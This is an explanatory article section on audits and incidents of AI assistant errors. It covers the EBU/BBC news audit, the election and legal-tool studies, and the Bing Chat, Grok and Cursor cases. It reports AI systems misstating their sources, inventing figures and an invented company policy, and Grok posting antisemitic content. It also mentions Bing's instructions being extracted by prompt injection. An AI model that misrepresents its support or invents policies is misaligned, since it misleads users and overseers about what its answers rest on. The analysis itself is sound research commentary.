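In the experiments so far, researchers mostly chose the system prompt. Auditors who test public assistants usually can't see the assistant's system prompt, so they learn how often the answers are wrong but not what rules the assistant was given. When a bad answer becomes news, part of the prompt sometimes becomes public, though a single incident is little evidence of how often the assistant fails.

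### News questions in 14 languages

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and weren't chosen for difficulty. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

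They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers. These included citing a source that didn't support the claim or giving no source at all. Significant problems with accuracy appeared in 20% of answers, and with context in 14%.

The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that were false. A correct answer with no link to a source could count towards it. The counts in the report's appendix show how much this matters for the ranking:

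| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. (The last column leaves out misquotations. With those included, all four assistants were between 18% and 22%.) Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34%.

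Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity made a worse error when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found no GPB coverage of the subject and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Anthropic's 2025 prompt for Sonnet 4.5 included a warning against overconfident claims of this kind, but the audit didn't cover Claude.

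The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU treats this as a sign of overconfidence, and a BBC evaluator complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation instead of saying "we don't know". But the organisers chose questions that as many broadcasters as possible had covered, so most presumably had answers, and a low refusal rate is unsurprising. The number of wrong answers is better evidence that the assistants should have refused more often.

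### The request in front of every question

Each question began with a request to use sources from the broadcaster running the test, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, and no other assistant did so in more than 4%. When Canada's CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini introduced a list of causes with "according to CBC News" but linked to five sources, none from CBC.

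The EBU suspects that the request caused this, and that Gemini complied only in its wording, without finding the matching articles. If so, this is a small example of an instruction changing what an answer claims about its support without changing the support. The testers didn't ask the same questions without the request, so the audit can't confirm it. Gemini's sourcing score might have been better with ordinary users, who rarely ask for a particular broadcaster.

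The test could also have made the assistants look better than they are in ordinary use, because many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites and lifted the blocks for the test.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they are pressing AI companies for more control over how assistants use their work. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't stop journalists from being strict with all of them. Still, many of the errors are beyond dispute, and ordinary users would have trouble finding them, since some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer.

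### Has it improved?

The BBC's own results allow a rough comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in the later round. That drop is too large to be chance, but the questions had changed as well as the assistants. The organisers had to settle the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which are hard for assistants. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, showed no improvement in accuracy.

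There has been at least one replication, which the readership research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented in January 2026. Its results were close to those from other countries (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which was by then more than a year old. The models tested for that figure included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is a poor estimate for the assistants of late 2026.

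The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact audited newer assistants. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, it put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, for a total of about 7,700 answers. The assistants were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation, but they gave wrong answers in the same confident tone as correct ones. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

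One of Gemini's errors shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a guess. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it replied 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August (14,526) and subtracted July's arrivals (2,316), so its figure included a day in August. An instruction not to guess might not have prevented this, because the model had real numbers and subtracted correctly. With a rule to label inferences, readers would at least have known that the figure came from a calculation and not from official statistics.

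Full Fact asked models every day when England had last won a major football trophy. Several correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others, so a tester who asked only once could have reported either result.

### Five per cent or forty

Two audits of AI answers about the US midterm elections of November 2026 found very different error rates. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search products. It found a clear factual error in 5.1% of the answers collected in October, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) compares this with a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, which found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers from eight models.

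Both audits could be right despite the gap. As in FACTS Grounding, an answer with more claims has more chances to fail. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 5% of one-claim answers contain an error, compared with about 40% of ten-claim answers. Longer answers or stricter scoring could produce most of the gap even if the assistants were equally accurate. The cause is unclear because the news agency AFP, which publicised Forum AI's result, didn't report how many questions the company asked or how it scored the answers.

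The choice of questions also affects an audit's results. In IFPG's audit, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could lead someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. In one of Forum AI's examples, Gemini 3.6 Flash made this kind of error, giving 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

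IFPG found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG ran part of its research through the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The objection is fair in principle, because the system prompt for Claude's apps doesn't apply to the API.

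IFPG answered that an internal comparison of the API and the website had given similar results. This is the closest these audits come to a test with and without the app's instructions, and it suggests that those instructions made little difference to errors about voting. But NPR gives no figures. The API and the website may also differ in more than the prompt, for example in how they search, and the effects of two such differences could cancel out.

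### When the sources are bad

McGill University researchers told a Canadian parliamentary committee about a cause of wrong answers unrelated to the prompt (Global News, *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*). Almost all newsrooms in Quebec had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles. In the last three weeks of the provincial election campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from one hobby website, which was full of errors and had been built by its owner with AI.

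An assistant that kept strictly to its search results would have repeated those errors. The broadcasters in the EBU study lifted their blocks on assistants for the test, so the audit would have missed this problem where those blocks usually apply.

The McGill researchers also noticed that ChatGPT stopped recommending a political party from one day to the next. OpenAI may have changed an instruction or something else. Researchers running an audit during the switch would have averaged results from two versions of the product without knowing it.

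Results can also differ between chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the summaries did worse. The EBU notes that Google's summaries run on Gemini, but an audit of the Gemini chatbot may still not apply to them.

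### Legal research tools

Legal research is a harder test of source-only answering, because the tools search large professional databases and lawyers check citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on just over 200 questions in 2024. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%.

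Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI answered about 65% accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only about 20%, because it left most of the rest incomplete or unanswered. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, roughly a fifth of Lexis+ AI's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinations.

LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as hallucination-free. A link to a real case can meet that description even if the case doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The companies didn't publish their prompts, so the audit can't show whether the tools had a weak instruction against speculation, failed to follow a strong one or retrieved the wrong cases.

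These results are now dated. The evaluation company Vals AI tested three other legal products and ChatGPT for its 2025 *Vals Legal AI Report* on legal research. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. The report didn't cover the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools, so it doesn't show whether they had improved.

### Developers' own figures

Unlike outside auditors, AI companies can test a model on questions like those users send. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported error rates on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing enabled.

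| Model | Factual claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The figure for GPT-4o is poor, and it is close to the 20% of ChatGPT answers in which the broadcasters' journalists found significant factual errors. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the questions and scoring differed, but it makes either figure harder to dismiss as propaganda.

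A model graded the claims and agreed with people on only about 75% of them. OpenAI said the grader tended to be right where they disagreed. Even so, that much disagreement is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

The card compares models but not prompts. A company with this test could easily run it with and without a sentence about guessing in the system prompt, and perhaps some have. The AA-Omniscience results in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 are no substitute for this comparison, because the benchmark's difficult questions don't resemble ordinary use.

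### Bing Chat's launch

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. Within days, a student, Kevin Liu, got it to print its instructions, as Edwards reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Microsoft later confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine. The instructions required the assistant to search whenever results might help and to tie its factual statements to those results. If the results were insufficient, it was to use only the facts in them.

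In *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), the engineer Dmitri Brereton checked the answers Microsoft had shown at the launch, including Bing's summary of a quarterly earnings report from the clothing company Gap.

| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% was the unadjusted figure) |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |

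The first error is a misreading, since the report gives 37.4% under another name. The other two are worse. Brereton couldn't find 5.9% anywhere in the document, so including it broke the rule against adding information, if that rule was in force.

The prompt in use during the demonstration may have differed from the one Liu extracted afterward, since Microsoft described the rules as an evolving list. If it was the same, the case would show that a strict source-only instruction doesn't prevent every invented figure, even with the right document available. Whether the instruction helped would still be unclear, because nobody outside Microsoft has seen what Bing would have written without it. Microsoft didn't explain the individual errors and said only that it expected mistakes during the preview.

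The model was an early version of GPT-4, so the rate of such errors in 2023 is of little interest now.

### Grok and "well substantiated"

xAI's chatbot Grok also replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and started publishing its system prompts. As a result, when Grok failed again in July, outsiders could read at least some of its instructions.

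The events of July ran roughly as follows:

- On 4 July, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced that Grok had improved significantly.
- On 6 July, xAI added a sentence to the published prompt. It told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Another new sentence told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.
- At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the code that feeds the bot on X.
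- On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI began deleting the posts and removed the sentence about politically incorrect claims.
- On 12 July, xAI apologised and published its explanation.

The sentence added on 6 July is a kind of anti-speculation instruction, because it sets a standard of evidence. Its permission is much easier to follow than its condition, since a model can act on the permission just by changing its tone. To meet the condition, the model has to judge whether a claim has good evidence, and the prompt doesn't define "well substantiated".

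Many people blamed this sentence, but xAI blamed several other instructions. According to xAI, the 7 July update had reactivated old code for 16 hours, which made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The instructions it blamed included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post. The line about giving offence wasn't in the prompts xAI had published, so readers who relied on the public copy would have studied the wrong sentence, or at least missed another that mattered.

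The dates partly support xAI's account. The worst posts came after the update, more than a day after the published sentence appeared. But by 6 July, before the update, Grok was already telling users that Jewish executives dominated the leadership of Hollywood studios. Copying the tone of other posts also can't explain one widely shared antisemitic reply. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston's objection that it appeared in a thread where no user had posted anything bigoted.

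The dates don't rule out the published sentence as a cause either. xAI removed both sets of instructions on 8 July, so the old lines never ran without the published sentence. The two may have caused the outburst together. Days later, Willison found the same sentence in a copy of the prompt for Grok 4, which didn't produce a comparable outburst, so the sentence probably wasn't enough by itself. However, Grok 4 was a different model, and the copy came from a chat app that wasn't replying to strangers' posts.

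xAI removed the old code and published a new prompt for the bot. It made another change after users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The revised prompt told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

### A support policy that didn't exist

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor were being logged out when they switched computers. One of them emailed the company's support address and got a reply from "Sam", an AI support bot, saying that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure, though no such policy existed. The user posted the reply online, and others announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then apologised for the incorrect reply and said a change intended to make login sessions more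 secure might have caused the logouts. Edwards describes the incident in *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025).

The reply was misleading because it presented an invented rule as company policy and appeared under a person's name. Cursor said it would label AI replies to support emails in future. Labeling addresses the use of a person's name, but a labeled reply can still contain an invented policy.

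Cursor didn't publish the bot's prompt, and at least four explanations fit the email equally well:

- The prompt had no rule about unsupported answers.
- It had one, and the model broke it.
- The bot searched the help pages, found something about security and sessions, and overread it.
- The prompt told the bot to resolve every complaint, and this outweighed a rule against guessing.

The first possibility would need a new instruction, and the third would need better help pages or a check on what those pages support. People who cite Cursor as proof that source-only instructions fail are assuming the second possibility, while those who cite it as proof that companies should write such instructions are assuming the first.

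### What is missing from both kinds of evidence

| Case | Wording known? | Output | Cause claimed | Cause shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Yes, but perhaps not the version in the demonstration | Invented and mislabelled financial figures | Mistakes expected in a preview | None |
| Grok, July 2025 | Partly; the published prompt lacked a line that xAI blamed | Antisemitic posts, praise of Hitler | Old instructions restored by a code update | Timing fits in part; no test results published |
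| Cursor, April 2025 | No | A false one-device policy | An error by the support bot | None |

An audit measures one version of the assistant, but finding the effect of an instruction requires comparing versions with and without it. Suppose an assistant has a rule against guessing and gets 14% of questions wrong. Without the rule, it might have got 20% wrong, or 14%, or 12% if the rule did harm. The auditor would record 14% in all three cases. Comparing two companies' assistants doesn't isolate the rule's effect either, because they also differ in model, search tools and answer length.

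Incidents have this problem too, and a worse one is that people publicize bad answers but rarely share the ones where a support bot says it doesn't know. If an assistant gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is outrageous, users will see 100 outrageous answers a day, and a few will reach the news. A rule that prevented 90% of them would still leave ten a day.

Incidents can show that an instruction does not always work, provided that the wording was in force at the time. They can also suggest which sentence to test. xAI says it ran such tests in July 2025, removing instructions to find those that had caused the posts. Such tests compare behavior with and without an instruction, a comparison missing from every audit and incident in this section. But xAI published only the sentences it blamed, not the number of runs or how often Grok misbehaved with and without each sentence, so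 outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the result.
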